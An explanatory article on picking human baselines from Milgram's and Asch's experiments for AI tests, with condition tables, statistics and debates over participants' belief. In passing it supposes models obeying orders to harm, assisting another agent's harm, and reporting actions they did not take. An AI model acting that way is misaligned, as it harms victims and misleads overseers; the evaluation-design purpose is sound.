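# Choosing a human baseline from the Milgram and Asch experiments for comparisons with AI

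## The two experiments and the figures usually quoted from them

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, run at Yale University in 1961 and 1962, measured how far ordinary adults would go in giving electric shocks to a stranger when a scientist told them to continue. The shocks were fake, but the participants were not supposed to know that. Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, published between 1951 and 1956, measured how often college students would say a plainly wrong answer aloud after hearing a whole group give it.

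Researchers have since put large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, through versions of both experiments. They usually compare a model's result with a human baseline, which is the result from people on a similar task. The usual baseline is 65% for Milgram and either 32% or about 37% for Asch.

### Milgram's procedure

The 65% comes from the first version of the experiment that Milgram published. For *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), Milgram recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from New Haven and the surrounding towns, through a newspaper advertisement and letters. They included postal clerks, schoolteachers, salesmen, engineers and labourers, and they expected to help with a study of memory and learning. Each received $4.50. The experimenter told them the money was theirs for turning up, whatever happened afterwards, so nobody would lose his pay by stopping.

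Every session had three roles. The experimenter, a stern-looking 31-year-old man in a grey technician's coat, gave the instructions. The teacher was the real participant. A mild-mannered 47-year-old accountant played the learner, and the participant took him for another volunteer.

The experimenter gave a cover story. He said that very little was known about how punishment affects learning in people, and that the study would pair different adults as teachers and learners to find out more. The two men then drew slips of paper from a hat for the roles. Milgram had written "Teacher" on both slips, so the participant always became the teacher but believed the draw was fair. He watched the experimenter strap the learner into a chair in the next room and attach an electrode to the learner's wrist. The experimenter said the shocks could be extremely painful but would cause no permanent tissue damage.

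Back in the main room, the teacher sat down at a machine with 30 switches in a row, running from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The labels under the switches went from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only XXX. To make the machine convincing, the experimenter gave the teacher a sample shock of 45 volts. Gibson (2019) notes in *The Obedience Experiments* that this was the only real shock in the procedure.

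The teacher read out a list of word pairs, then tested the learner by reading the first word of a pair and four possible partners. The learner answered by pressing one of four buttons, which lit up a number on top of the machine. He followed a script with roughly three wrong answers for every right one. For each wrong answer, the teacher was supposed to give a shock one switch higher than the last.

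A complete shock cycle had five steps. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy later used them to score the surviving tape recordings, in work that Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, reported:

1. Read the test question aloud.
2. Judge the learner's answer, and say "wrong" if it was wrong.
3. Announce the voltage.
4. Press the switch.
5. Read out the correct answer.

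Milgram had the teacher say the voltage aloud so that he would keep noticing how strong the shocks had become. Only the fourth step counts toward the obedience measure. A text version that only asks a model repeatedly whether it will continue keeps that step but drops the other four, which were much of what occupied the human teachers.

In the 1963 version, the learner gave no sign of protest until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. The experimenter told the teacher to wait five to ten seconds, treat silence as a wrong answer and carry on. The learner pounded again at 315 volts, and the teacher heard nothing more from him. The spoken protests that many people associate with the experiment come from other conditions (versions of the experiment, each with its own set-up and group of participants), but retellings tend to blend the conditions together. For example,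 Uzelac and Yang's *Obedience to Authority* cites the 1963 article but describes a learner who demands his release at 150 volts.

When a teacher hesitated or said he wanted to stop, the experimenter answered with scripted sentences that Milgram called prods. The first was "Please continue" or "Please go on." If that failed, the experimenter said "The experiment requires that you continue." The third prod was "It is absolutely essential that you continue." A teacher who still held out heard the fourth and last, "You have no other choice, you must go on." The experimenter had to use them in this order, in a firm but polite voice, and he started again from the first each time the teacher balked. He had two further prods for specific worries. If a teacher asked about lasting injury, the experimenter repeated that the shocks did no permanent damage. If a teacher said that the learner wanted to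 stop, the experimenter replied that he must go on, "whether the learner likes it or not," until the learner knew every pair.

The session ended when the teacher refused to go on after the fourth prod, or when he reached the top of the scale. Gibson, following Milgram's 1974 book, adds that a teacher who got that far had to give the 450-volt shock three times before the experimenter stopped the session.

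Milgram recorded the highest switch each man pressed, as a score from 0 to 30. He also classed each man as "obedient" if he pressed the last switch and "defiant" if he broke off before it. Pressing the last switch is called full obedience, and the obedience rate is the share of participants in a condition who do so. Nearly everyone who quotes Milgram uses this yes-or-no measure, which is cruder than the score. In the 1963 group, 14 men stopped between 300 and 375 volts, and the other 26 went to the end. The man who quit after giving 25 shocks counts as defiant, just as he would if he had refused to press the first switch.

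The measure also does not record how a person behaved before reaching the end. Milgram saw participants sweat, tremble, stutter and dig their fingernails into their flesh, and some of the fully obedient men expressed the same fears as those who refused to continue. A model that objects at every step but still complies would score the same as one that complies without objecting.

### Asch's procedure

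Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, tested 123 male students from three colleges, one at a time. Unlike Milgram's experiment, his had no victim and nobody giving orders. A fellow student brought each participant to a classroom, explaining that an experiment on visual judgment needed one more person. There he joined a group, usually of seven to nine students. The others were all students acting parts they had rehearsed with the experimenter.

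The experimenter showed the group two cards, one with a single vertical line and the other with three lines numbered 1 to 3. The students had to pick the numbered line that was the same length as the single line, and they called out their choices in seat order. The actors always left the second-to-last seat for the participant, so he heard almost all of their answers before giving his own. A few actors asked the experimenter to clarify the instructions, pretending to hear them for the first time.

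There were 18 trials. On six of them, including the first two, the actors answered correctly, which made them look trustworthy. On the other 12, the critical trials, they all chose the same wrong line, which was 0.75 to 1.75 inches too long or too short. Yielding means giving the majority's wrong answer on a critical trial, and independence means not giving it.

Asch's experiment had no equivalent of Milgram's prods. Asch had told the actors to speak clearly, but not to argue, look straight at the participant or act surprised at what he said. The experimenter noted each answer without comment. Any pressure the participant felt came from hearing the others and having to speak in front of them. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955), a magazine account of the work, reports that in the few cases where a participant showed suspicion, the experimenter stopped the session and Asch left the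 result out.

Asch also measured how hard the lines were to judge without group pressure. He had a control group of 37 other students write down their judgments without knowing what their neighbours had put. Thirty-five of them made no mistakes on the critical comparisons, and the group as a whole got 0.7% wrong. The participants in the main experiment were just as accurate when the actors told the truth, making three errors in 738 answers on the neutral trials. This control is important when adapting the experiment to AI. If a model cannot answer a question reliably on its own, its wrong answers in front of a unanimous group may be ordinary mistakes, and no one can tell how much the group influenced them.

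### What the quoted percentages count

The 65% is a share of people, 26 of the 40 men in the 1963 condition. It applies only to that condition. Across the 19 conditions that Gibson tabulates from Milgram's book, the share ranges from 0% to 92.5%.

Asch's figure is a share of answers. His 123 participants each gave 12 critical answers, 1,476 in all, and 36.8% of those were wrong. The average participant erred on between four and five of the 12 trials, though individuals ranged from none to all. Asch counted every error on a critical trial, even when the participant chose the wrong line that the actors had not picked, so 36.8% slightly overstates how often participants gave the actors' answer. Asch had good reason to attribute the extra errors to the majority, because people judging alone made almost none.

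The 32% comes from Asch's earlier report, published in 1951, on 50 students. It is also a share of answers, but secondary accounts are unreliable about this. Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment*, a widely available study guide, gives 32% as the proportion of participants who conformed, but states in its summary that about a third of critical answers matched the majority's choice. Only the description in the summary is consistent with the guide's other figure, that about 75% of participants yielded at least once.

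A compliance rate can change greatly depending on whether it counts decisions or people. Milgram's 40 men gave 1,080 shocks in total, calculated from the point at which each one stopped, and 14 of them eventually refused. They gave the next shock on nearly 99% of occasions, counting each decision as Asch did, although only 65% of the men were obedient to the end. A researcher who compares how often a model agreed to the next shock with the 65% figure is therefore comparing two different quantities.

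### Three uses of a human baseline

Researchers compare models with people for different purposes, and the purpose decides which human figure is relevant.

One use of the comparison is to test whether a model simulates people faithfully. A social scientist might want to run a cheap trial on a model before recruiting human participants, or to explore a situation that would be unethical to stage. The model should then behave as people do, including when they behave badly. Another use is to test whether a model is at least as trustworthy as people, for instance before it takes over work in which someone may give it a harmful instruction. In that case, a lower obedience rate than the human one is welcome. The third use is to test whether changes in the situation that make people more or less likely to obey or conform have a similar effect on the model.

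Suppose that a model plays the teacher in a text version of the 1963 procedure and goes to 450 volts in 50% of runs.

If the aim is to simulate Milgram's participants, the human baseline is the 65% from the same condition, and the model falls 15 points short. The voltages at which it stops should also match. A model that often quit at 150 volts would be a poor simulation of men who all went to at least 300, even if its obedience rate was exactly 65%.

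To decide whether the model can be trusted with a job, we need to compare it with the people who would otherwise do that job, given the same instructions. That calls for a matched human arm, a group of people newly tested on the same task, wording and scoring as the AI system. Their rate could be far from Milgram's 65%. Milgram gave 14 Yale psychology students a detailed description of his set-up and asked how many people out of 100 would go to the end; their average answer was 1.2. The students were predicting what others would do, not making the choice themselves, and Milgram thought their distance from the actual situation might explain why they were so far out. People who only read about the laboratory, as a language model does, may well respond differently from people who sit in it. If 10% of a matched human arm went to 450 volts, the model, at 50%, would be much less trustworthy than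 those people, even though its rate is below 65%.

If the aim is to compare causes of obedience, the human baseline has to be a difference between conditions rather than a single rate. When the teacher could hear the learner protesting from the next room, 62.5% of Milgram's participants were fully obedient. When the learner sat in the same room, 40% were, so the baseline is a drop of 22.5 points. A model that obeys 50% of the time in both versions does not show this effect, even though its rate is fairly close to both human rates. A model that falls from 30% to 8% shows almost the same drop as people did, although it obeys far less often.

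## Matching an AI test to one of Milgram's conditions

Milgram ran 23 conditions between August 1961 and May 1962, so anyone choosing a human baseline has to decide which of them an AI test most resembles. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) list the number of obedient participants in every condition, which they confirmed from Milgram's handwritten data sheets.

The table gives their counts, using the condition numbers from Milgram's archive notes. It has no condition 21 because Milgram gave that number to a survey of people who predicted the outcome without taking part. Unless the table says otherwise, the teacher was a man, the learner protested aloud from the next room, and the experimenter stayed with the teacher.

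| No. | No. in Milgram's 1974 book | What set the condition apart | Full obedience | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No feedback: the learner pounds on the wall but never speaks | 26 of 40 (65%) | 50–78% |
| 2 | 2 | Voice feedback: the learner's spoken protests come through the wall | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 47–76% |
| 3 | 3 | Proximity: the learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) | 26–55% |
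| 4 | 4 | Touch: the teacher holds the learner's hand on a shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) | 18–45% |
| 5 | 5 | Coronary trouble: the learner also complains about his heart | 26 of 40 (65%) | 50–78% |
| 6 | 6 | Different actors: condition 5 with a new experimenter and learner | 20 of 40 (50%) | 35–65% |
| 7 | 17 | Group pressure to disobey: two fellow teachers, both actors, refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) | 4–23% |
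| 8 | 9 | Learner's proviso: the learner takes part only on condition that he can leave when he wants | 16 of 40 (40%) | 26–55% |
| 9 | none | Group pressure to obey: two fellow teachers urge the participant on | 29 of 40 (72.5%) | 57–84% |
| 10 | 12 | Conflicting instructions: the experimenter says stop, the learner wants to continue | 20 of 20 obeyed by stopping | not pooled |
| 11 | none | Group choice: three teachers each propose a shock level and the lowest counts; the two actors always propose an increase | 7 of 40 (17.5%) | 9–32% |
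| 12 | 14 | Role reversal: the experimenter takes the shocks and the learner gives the orders | 20 of 20 obeyed by stopping | not pooled |
| 13 | 18 | Non-trigger position: the participant reads the words and another teacher presses the switches | 37 of 40 (92.5%) | 80–97% |
| 14 | 11 | Carte blanche: the teacher chooses every shock level himself | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 0–13% |
| 15 | 15 | Good/bad experimenter: one experimenter says stop, another says continue | 4 of 20 (20%) | 8–42% |
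| 16 | 16 | Experimenter becomes learner: one of two experimenters takes the learner's place | 13 of 20 (65%) | 43–82% |
| 17 | none | Teacher in charge: the experimenter leaves and puts a fellow teacher in charge of shock levels | 11 of 20 (55%) | 34–74% |
| 18 | 7 | No experimenter: he leaves, and the teacher can telephone him | 9 of 40 (22.5%) | 12–38% |
| 19 | none | Authority from afar: he leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 (37.5%) | 24–53% |
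| 20 | 8 | Women: all the teachers are women | 26 of 40 (65%) | 50–78% |
| 22 | 13 | Peer authority: the experimenter leaves without setting shock levels, and a fellow teacher suggests them | 4 of 20 (20%) | 8–42% |
| 23 | 10 | Bridgeport: condition 5 in a shabby city office with no visible link to Yale | 19 of 40 (47.5%) | 33–63% |
| 24 | none | Intimate relationships: the learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) | 5–36% |

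Four different set-ups produced an obedience rate of 65%, so the percentage alone does not identify a condition. Condition numbers are also ambiguous because Milgram's 1974 book covers only 18 of the 23 conditions and renumbers ten of them. For example, "Experiment 7" in the book has an absent experimenter (22.5%), whereas condition 7 in the archive has two defiant peers (10%). A paper should therefore give the condition's name and describe the set-up.

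Published figures for the same condition sometimes disagree. Macmillan's *Results for Some of Milgram’s Experimental Conditions*, a textbook table, gives 0% for the condition in which two experimenters disagreed, while Haslam and colleagues give 4 of 20. That condition had two parts. The first ended at 150 volts, which did not give every participant a chance to defy the experimenter, so Haslam and colleagues counted the second. In Milgram's account of the first part, one man stopped before the disagreement, 18 when it began, and one a step later, which supports the 0%. The textbook table also gives 20.5% for the absent experimenter, which cannot be a share of 40 people, since eight people would be 20% and nine would be 22.5%.

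### How precise a rate from 40 people is

If Milgram had tested another 40 men in the same set-up, the number who obeyed would probably not have been exactly 26 again. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true rate that allows for this chance variation. Over many repeated samples, about 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate.

The intervals in the table use Wilson's formula, which works well for small groups. Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of people, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

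- centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)
- half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 26 of 40, p is 0.65 and n is 40:

- centre = (0.65 + 0.048) ÷ 1.096 = 0.637
- half-width = 1.96 × √(0.00569 + 0.00060) ÷ 1.096 = 0.142

The interval runs from 49.5% to 77.9%. A model that obeys in 55% or 75% of runs is therefore not clearly different from the men in the 1963 condition, even before accounting for uncertainty in the model's own rate. The interval accounts only for chance in who took part, not for differences between the people who answered Milgram's advertisement and everyone else, or for changes in how the experimenter behaved from one session to the next.

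Conditions 5 and 6 show how much two similar groups could differ. Milgram used the same script in both and changed only the actors, yet 26 of 40 men obeyed in one group and 20 of 40 in the other. The gap is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 21 points either way, so it may be due to the actors or to chance.

The same problem affects the Bridgeport condition, which writers often cite as evidence that Yale's prestige increased obedience. The obedience rate was 47.5% in Bridgeport, compared with 65% in the Yale condition with the same script but only 50% in the Yale condition with different actors. Milgram did not consider the drop in Bridgeport statistically significant.

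### The pooled rate of 43.6%

A researcher who does not want to rely on one small group might prefer an average across conditions. Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 conditions and found that 323 of 740 participants, or 43.6%, reached 450 volts.

The pooled rate leaves out conditions 10 and 12 because going to 450 volts meant something different there. In condition 10, the experimenter called a halt after 150 volts, but the learner insisted on continuing, saying that a friend of his had gone to the end and that stopping would be an affront to his manliness. In condition 12, the experimenter was strapped into the chair and asked to be let out, while the man who should have been the learner urged the teacher on. All 40 participants in these two conditions obeyed the experimenter by stopping, but counting them by voltage would class them as disobedient and lower the pooled rate to 323 of 780, or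 41.4%. Counting them as obedient would raise it to 363 of 780, or 46.5%, but would mix people who stopped on request with people who gave the maximum shock.

The pooled rate also depends on which conditions Milgram chose to run, and how often. In three of them (11, 14 and 22), nobody with authority told the teacher to raise the shocks. In those three conditions, 12 of the 100 participants went to the end, and excluding all 100 makes the pooled rate 48.6%. Running more conditions with defiant peers would have lowered the pooled rate, and running more in which someone else pressed the switches would have raised it.

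*Revisiting Milgram's shocking obedience experiments*, a summary in The Conversation by the researchers who pooled the data, points out that most of Milgram's participants disobeyed. This is a useful correction to the idea that most people will obey whatever the circumstances. But the pooled obedience rate of 43.6% is a poor human baseline for an AI test, because it averages across different conditions, while the test has a particular authority and a particular victim.

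### Which features changed obedience

Haslam and colleagues used the same data to ask which features of the situation made a difference. They described each condition with 14 codes:

- **Learner:** whether he mentioned heart trouble at the start; whether he insisted on a right to leave.
- **Teacher:** whether the teachers were women; whether fellow teachers pressed the participant to obey; whether they pressed him to disobey.
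- **Experimenter:** whether there were two; whether a peer took over the role; whether nobody ordered higher shocks; whether the instructions conflicted.
- **Teacher and learner:** whether they knew each other; how close they were; whether someone else pressed the switch.
- **Experimenter and teacher:** whether the experimenter left.
- **Setting:** whether the experiment took place away from Yale.

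Thirteen of the codes were yes-or-no. The code for closeness ranged from 0, when the learner only pounded on the wall, to 3, when the teacher had to hold the learner's hand down.

The researchers then ran a logistic regression, a model that estimates how each feature changes the odds of an outcome while holding the other features constant. Odds compare the number of people who did something with the number who did not, so 25 obedient men out of 40 gives odds of 25 to 15. Eight features had a statistically significant effect. The last column below shows the published coefficients converted into changes in the odds.

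| Feature | Conditions with the feature | Odds of full obedience |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody orders higher shocks | 11, 14, 22 | divided by 16 |
| Fellow teachers refuse | 7 | divided by 12 |
| Someone else presses the switch | 13 | multiplied by 9 |
| The learner is a friend or relative | 24 | divided by 8 |
| Two experimenters disagree | 15 | divided by 7 |
| A peer takes over the experimenter's role | 17, 22 | multiplied by 4 |
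| The experimenter leaves | 17, 18, 19, 22 | divided by 3 |
| The learner is closer | 3 and 4 closest, 1 furthest | lower the closer he is |

Holding other features constant can change a comparison considerably. In Milgram's experiments, 65% of women obeyed, against 42% of all other participants, but the others included men who had defiant peers or could choose their own shock levels. Once the regression allowed for such features, the difference between women and men disappeared, as did an apparent link between the learner's heart trouble and higher obedience.

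Putting a peer in the experimenter's role, a feature Haslam and colleagues called "illegitimacy", seems to have made people more obedient, even though the plain rates were 38% with it and 44% without it. The discrepancy probably comes from other features of the two conditions that had a peer in this role. In both, the experimenter had left the room. When he left without putting a peer in charge, in conditions 18 and 19, only 30% of participants obeyed, compared with 55% in "teacher in charge". In "peer authority", there was also no order to give higher shocks, and 20% obeyed, compared with 10% in the other two conditions without such an order. The regression attributes both differences to the peer. Haslam and colleagues warn that the effect may be unreliable because the features overlap so heavily.

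The finding is not a reason to expect people to obey a peer more readily than a scientist. The fellow teacher in condition 17 had some authority because the experimenter had put him in charge.

Four of the eight effects (defiant peers, someone else at the switch, a friend as learner and disagreeing experimenters) each rest on a single condition. If anything else about one of those conditions affected obedience, the regression cannot separate its effect from that of the named feature. Milgram added conditions as questions occurred to him and rarely combined their features systematically. His data therefore cannot show, for example, whether defiant peers would matter as much after the experimenter had left.

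Haslam and colleagues add that their codes leave out what participants believed about the shocks and how the experimenter departed from his script. Tape recordings show that he often went beyond the four standard prods.

The friend-or-relative condition produced a striking result, but there is little evidence behind it. Milgram never published it. *Milgram's Unpublished Obedience Variation and its Historical Relevance* (Rochat and Blass, 2014) reports that he ran it in May 1962, as the last condition of the series. According to Experimental History's *The secret shock study*, participants brought a relative, friend or neighbour, and one of each pair became the learner. Once the learner was in the other room, a second experimenter, sometimes Milgram himself, came in and explained what was going on. Three of the 20 teachers (15%) went to 450 volts, compared with 62.5% in the comparable condition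 with a stranger. The drop is large, but the confidence interval around the 15% runs from 5% to 36%.

### Accounts that merge conditions

Researchers often write an AI version of Milgram's experiment from a summary, and many summaries combine the results of one condition with the script of another. The Open University's course page *Psychological research, obedience and ethics* does this. It reports that all 40 participants reached 300 volts, five stopped there and 26 went to the end, which are the results of condition 1 from the 1963 article. But its script comes from another condition, in which participants heard the learner scream at 300 volts that he refused to answer any more, and heard more prolonged screaming at 330.

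In Milgram's description of condition 1, the learner only pounded on the wall. The screams match a script for a later condition, which Macmillan reprints from Milgram's 1974 book. In that script, the learner also shouts at 330 volts that his heart is bothering him.

The course page also gives 368 volts as the average voltage at which participants stopped. The 1963 break-off points average 405 volts, counting 450 for participants who went to the end, so the 368 figure probably comes from a different condition too.

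Scientific American's *Culture of Shock* makes a smaller error. It describes the voice-feedback condition, in which the learner demands to be released, but reports that 26 of 40 subjects obeyed, when the correct number is 25. The figure of 26 (65%) comes from the first official run, which *Milgram's Obedience to Authority experiments* (2011), a history of the research based on Milgram's papers, calls the "remote condition". Milgram may have added to the confusion by writing in *The Perils of Obedience*, a magazine article for general readers, that 25 of the 40 subjects in "the first experiment" obeyed.

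The mix-up hardly matters for the obedience rate, because the number of people who obeyed differed by only one between conditions 1 and 2. It matters much more for when people stopped. In condition 1, the learner made no protest before 300 volts, and nobody stopped before then. In the conditions with spoken protests, some people stopped much earlier. One electrical engineer refused to go on at 255 volts because the learner was screaming to get out.

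A model that reads the learner's spoken protests and stops at 150 volts, when he first demands to be released, should be compared with people who heard the same demand, some of whom also stopped there.

### Finding the closest condition

The best way to match an AI test to one of Milgram's conditions is to start from what happens in the test: who gives the orders, what the victim does, what the model itself has to do, and who else is involved. The table pairs common features of AI tests with their nearest equivalents in Milgram's experiments. "Agent" here means an AI system that can take actions, such as running a program or sending a message.

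| Feature of the AI test | Closest condition | Human obedience rate |
|---|---|---|
| An authority replies to each objection; the victim protests in words | 2, or 5 and 6 if he mentions his heart | 62.5%; 65% and 50% |
| An authority replies to each objection; the victim only bangs on the wall, then falls silent | 1 | 65% |
| The victim shows no distress at all | an early pilot study | close to 100% |
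| The authority leaves instructions and does not stay | 19; 18 if the model can still contact the authority | 37.5%; 22.5% |
| The model chooses how severe the harm is | 14 | 2.5% |
| The model does supporting work while another agent causes the harm | 13 | 92.5% |
| Other agents refuse partway through | 7 | 10% |
| Other agents urge the model on | 9 | 72.5% |
| Another agent gives the orders | 17 if the authority appointed it; 22 if not | 55%; 20% |
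| Two equal authorities disagree | 15 | 0% or 20%, depending on the part |
| The authority says stop and the victim says continue | 10 | all 20 stopped |

**Authority.** Many AI tests put the instructions in a system prompt, which is text a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. If nobody replies when the model objects, the test has no equivalent of the experimenter who sat a few feet away and used the prods, so Milgram's condition with recorded instructions is a closer match.

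The choice of condition can reverse a conclusion. A model that goes to the end in 45% of runs when instructed only by a system prompt would look less obedient than people compared with the usual 65%, but slightly more obedient compared with the 37.5% for recorded instructions. The interval for the recorded condition (24% to 53%) is too wide to conclude that the model differs from people in that condition.

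When the experimenter issued his orders by telephone, several participants gave weaker shocks than he had asked for, and some assured him that they were raising the level as instructed. An AI test in which the authority is absent should therefore record both what the model did and what it reported doing. If it records only open refusals, it will miss this hidden disobedience.

In Milgram's pilot study, the learner did not protest, and virtually every participant went to the end of the shock scale. Milgram then added protests so that he could see differences between people. A simple text test in which the learner only gives wrong answers is closer to that pilot than to any of the 23 conditions.

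If the learner protests, the timing of his protests should follow one script throughout. In condition 2, he grunted at 75 volts, shouted at 120 that the shocks were becoming painful, demanded to be released at 150, and refused to answer from 300. After 330 volts he was silent. Condition 5 added complaints about his heart at 150, 195 and 330 volts.

The conditions with the learner close by have no real equivalent in text. From 150 volts in the touch condition, the teacher had to force the learner's hand onto the shock plate. Telling a model that it is doing this does not put it in the same position. The fall in human obedience as the learner came closer can still serve as a pattern for comparison, but the touch condition's 30% obedience rate is not a suitable baseline for a model that only reads about the contact.

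The baseline depends partly on what the model does. In condition 13, the participant read out the word pairs while another teacher pressed the shock switches. A model that prepares data for another agent's harmful action is in a comparable position, so the human baseline is the 92.5% obedience rate from that condition. An obedience rate of 80% would be below that baseline, though it would look high against the usual 65%.

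The comparison does not extend to a model that orders another agent to cause harm. None of Milgram's conditions gave the participant that role.

Condition 14 instead serves as a check on whether orders matter at all. When teachers chose the shock level themselves, 38 of the 40 never went beyond 150 volts. A researcher can run the same check on a model by removing the orders and letting it choose the level. If it still goes to 450 volts, its result in the main test is weak evidence about its obedience.

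**Other people or agents.** In condition 7, one of the two defiant teachers stopped after the 150-volt shock and the other after the 210-volt shock, and both stayed in the room. So the participant had worked alongside them, seen them refuse, and seen that nothing bad happened to them. A prompt that only mentions that others have refused leaves most of this out.

When two authorities give conflicting instructions, obedience depends on whether one seems to outrank the other. In Milgram's experiments, nearly everyone stopped as soon as two experimenters of equal standing disagreed. But when one of the two had taken the learner's place, 13 of 20 participants ignored his protests and obeyed the other. Milgram concluded that people look for whoever is in charge and obey them. An AI test with conflicting instructions should therefore specify whether the model is told which source ranks higher, because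 the human baseline is 0% obedience in the first condition and 65% in the second.

Some tests combine features that Milgram never combined, such as an absent authority and agents that refuse. Multiplying the odds from the regression to estimate a human rate for such a test assumes that each feature has the same effect regardless of the others, and Milgram's data cannot support that assumption. The researcher therefore needs a matched human arm to measure the rate.

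## Judging whether participants believed the shocks were real

Milgram counted participants as obedient whether or not they believed the shocks were real. But a participant who had worked out that the learner was an actor was only playing along with a scientist, not obeying an order he thought would hurt someone. If many of the obedient participants saw through the deception, the 65% obedience rate overstates how readily people obey orders to do harm.

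Participants could believe that the learner was getting no shocks, that the shocks were painful but harmless, or that the learner was in danger. The experimenter encouraged the second belief by assuring them that the shocks would cause no permanent damage. Researchers' figures for belief differ widely, partly because they have asked about different parts of this range.

### The experimenter's calm as a sign of safety

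*On the Ecological Validity of Laboratory Deceptions* (Orne and Holland, 1968) argued that most participants probably realised nobody was getting hurt. Volunteers know that psychologists often disguise the purpose of a study, so they look for clues to what is really going on. When the instructions conflict with what they see, they tend to trust what they see.

In Milgram's laboratory, the teacher saw a scientist calmly taking notes while a man demanded to be let out. A responsible scientist would not let a volunteer suffer serious harm for a supposedly routine memory study, so the teacher could reasonably conclude that the man was not being seriously harmed. The teacher's own job was another clue, because the experimenter could just as easily have read out the words and pressed the switches himself.

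Orne and Holland compared Milgram's experiment to a magic trick in which one volunteer releases a guillotine blade over another's neck. The first volunteer may laugh nervously, but pulls the lever anyway because he knows the trick is safe.

They also had experimental evidence from a 1965 study, in which Orne and a colleague told people to throw fuming nitric acid at a research assistant. Five of six hypnotised participants did it, and so did all six who were only pretending to be hypnotised. Participants also agreed to pick up a snake they knew to be poisonous and to take a coin out of the acid with their bare fingers. Afterwards they said they had never doubted that the researchers had protected everyone from serious harm. The researchers' colleagues, who were not participants in an experiment, all refused to do any of this.

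Holland then repeated Milgram's voice-feedback condition for a doctoral thesis in 1967, with some extra moans from the learner. When he questioned participants carefully afterwards, three-quarters said they had not really believed the deception. He also told one group beforehand that there was something "fishy" about the experiment, and another that the shocks were only a tenth as strong as labelled. Neither group's obedience differed significantly from that of the regular participants. All three groups showed similar signs of anxiety, and a second experimenter who did not know which group was which could not tell them apart. The sweating and trembling that Milgram saw are therefore weak evidence that his participants believed the shocks were real.

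Holland's result could mean that the regular participants were already about as suspicious as the people he tipped off. It could also mean that belief has little effect on obedience, in which case Milgram's rates need little correction. The group told that the shocks were weaker still had reason to think they were giving someone real shocks, so their behaviour does not show what people do when they know the shocks are fake.

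Orne and Holland's argument also affects comparisons between conditions. They suggested that obedience fell when the learner was in the same room because a good actor is more convincing at close range. If they were right, part of the drop from 62.5% to 40% came from stronger belief that the shocks were real, rather than from the learner's closeness itself. A model given text versions of both conditions doesn't see a more convincing actor in one of them, so it might show a smaller drop for that reason alone.

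### Milgram's questionnaire

Milgram replied in 1972 with answers to a questionnaire he had mailed to his participants. Of the 780 participants, 658 answered the question about what they had believed during the experiment. The table breaks down their answers. The last column, calculated from Milgram's counts, is the obedience rate among the people who gave each answer.

| What the participant reported believing | Obedient (290) | Defiant (368) | Everyone (658) | Obedience rate |
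|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully believed the learner was getting painful shocks | 47.9% | 62.5% | 56.1% | 38% |
| Had some doubts, but thought he probably was | 25.9% | 22.6% | 24.0% | 47% |
| Was not sure | 6.2% | 6.0% | 6.1% | 45% |
| Had some doubts, and thought he probably was not | 16.2% | 7.6% | 11.4% | 63% |
| Was certain he was not | 3.8% | 1.4% | 2.4% | 69% |

Milgram answered Orne and Holland by adding the first two rows together, which showed that 80.1% of participants had "fully" or "probably" believed the shocks were real (Russell, 2024, *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies*). In *The Use and Misuse of the Experimental Method in Social Psychology*, Brannigan (2021) instead stresses the first row. Only 56% of participants had fully believed the shocks were real, and among obedient participants the share was less than half.

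Researchers still disagree about how much the obedient and defiant groups differed in belief. In Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, Niemi, Machery and Doris say they found "very similar levels of belief" in the two groups when they reanalyzed Milgram's data. In the table, the gap is 15 percentage points for full belief. If probable belief counts too, 74% of obedient participants and 85% of defiant ones reported believing the shocks were real, a gap of 11 points. The difference is too large to ignore when correcting a baseline.

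### Obedience among believers and doubters

The most detailed evidence on belief and obedience comes from an unpublished analysis by Milgram's research assistant, Taketo Murata. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues found it in Milgram's archive and re-examined it in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2020). For each condition, Murata compared the average maximum shock given by participants who said they had fully believed the shocks were real with the average for everyone else.

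In 18 of the 23 conditions, participants who fully believed the shocks were real stopped at a lower average shock level than the others. If belief and obedience were unrelated, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. Murata compared people within the same condition, so the pattern cannot be explained just by some conditions being more convincing and also producing less obedience.

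Perry told PsyPost that obedience was less "unreasoning and automatic" than Milgram had claimed (*Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram’s experiments casts doubts on his claims*, 2019). spiked's *The Nazis were not ‘just following orders’* (2020) repeats her figure that participants who believed the shocks were real were two and a half times more likely to defy the experimenter. This is close to a ratio of odds if the comparison is between people who at least probably believed and people who at least probably did not. It cannot be a ratio of defiance rates, because 62% of full believers defied the experimenter, compared with 48% of everyone else.

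All of this evidence depends on what people reported long after their sessions. According to The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study*, Milgram sent the questionnaire with a report explaining the deception, so everyone who read the report knew that the shocks had been fake. Obedient participants then had a motive to say they had suspected this, because it made their behaviour look less cruel. Brannigan (2013) recounts in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Experiments* that Milgram dismissed the reports of doubt on these grounds. Defiant participants had a motive to say they had believed the shocks were real, since refusing is more admirable if the danger seemed real. Both motives would make belief and defiance look more closely linked than they were.

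Even if everyone answered honestly, obedience may have caused doubt rather than the other way around. Someone who went to 450 volts had seen the experimenter ignore far more distress than someone who stopped at 150, and so had much more reason to start doubting that the shocks were real.

Participants could also have hidden their doubts. Orne and Holland described a "pact of ignorance", in which participants who see through a deception keep quiet to avoid spoiling the researcher's data. This was probably a bigger problem in interviews right after a session than in a questionnaire that came with an explanation.

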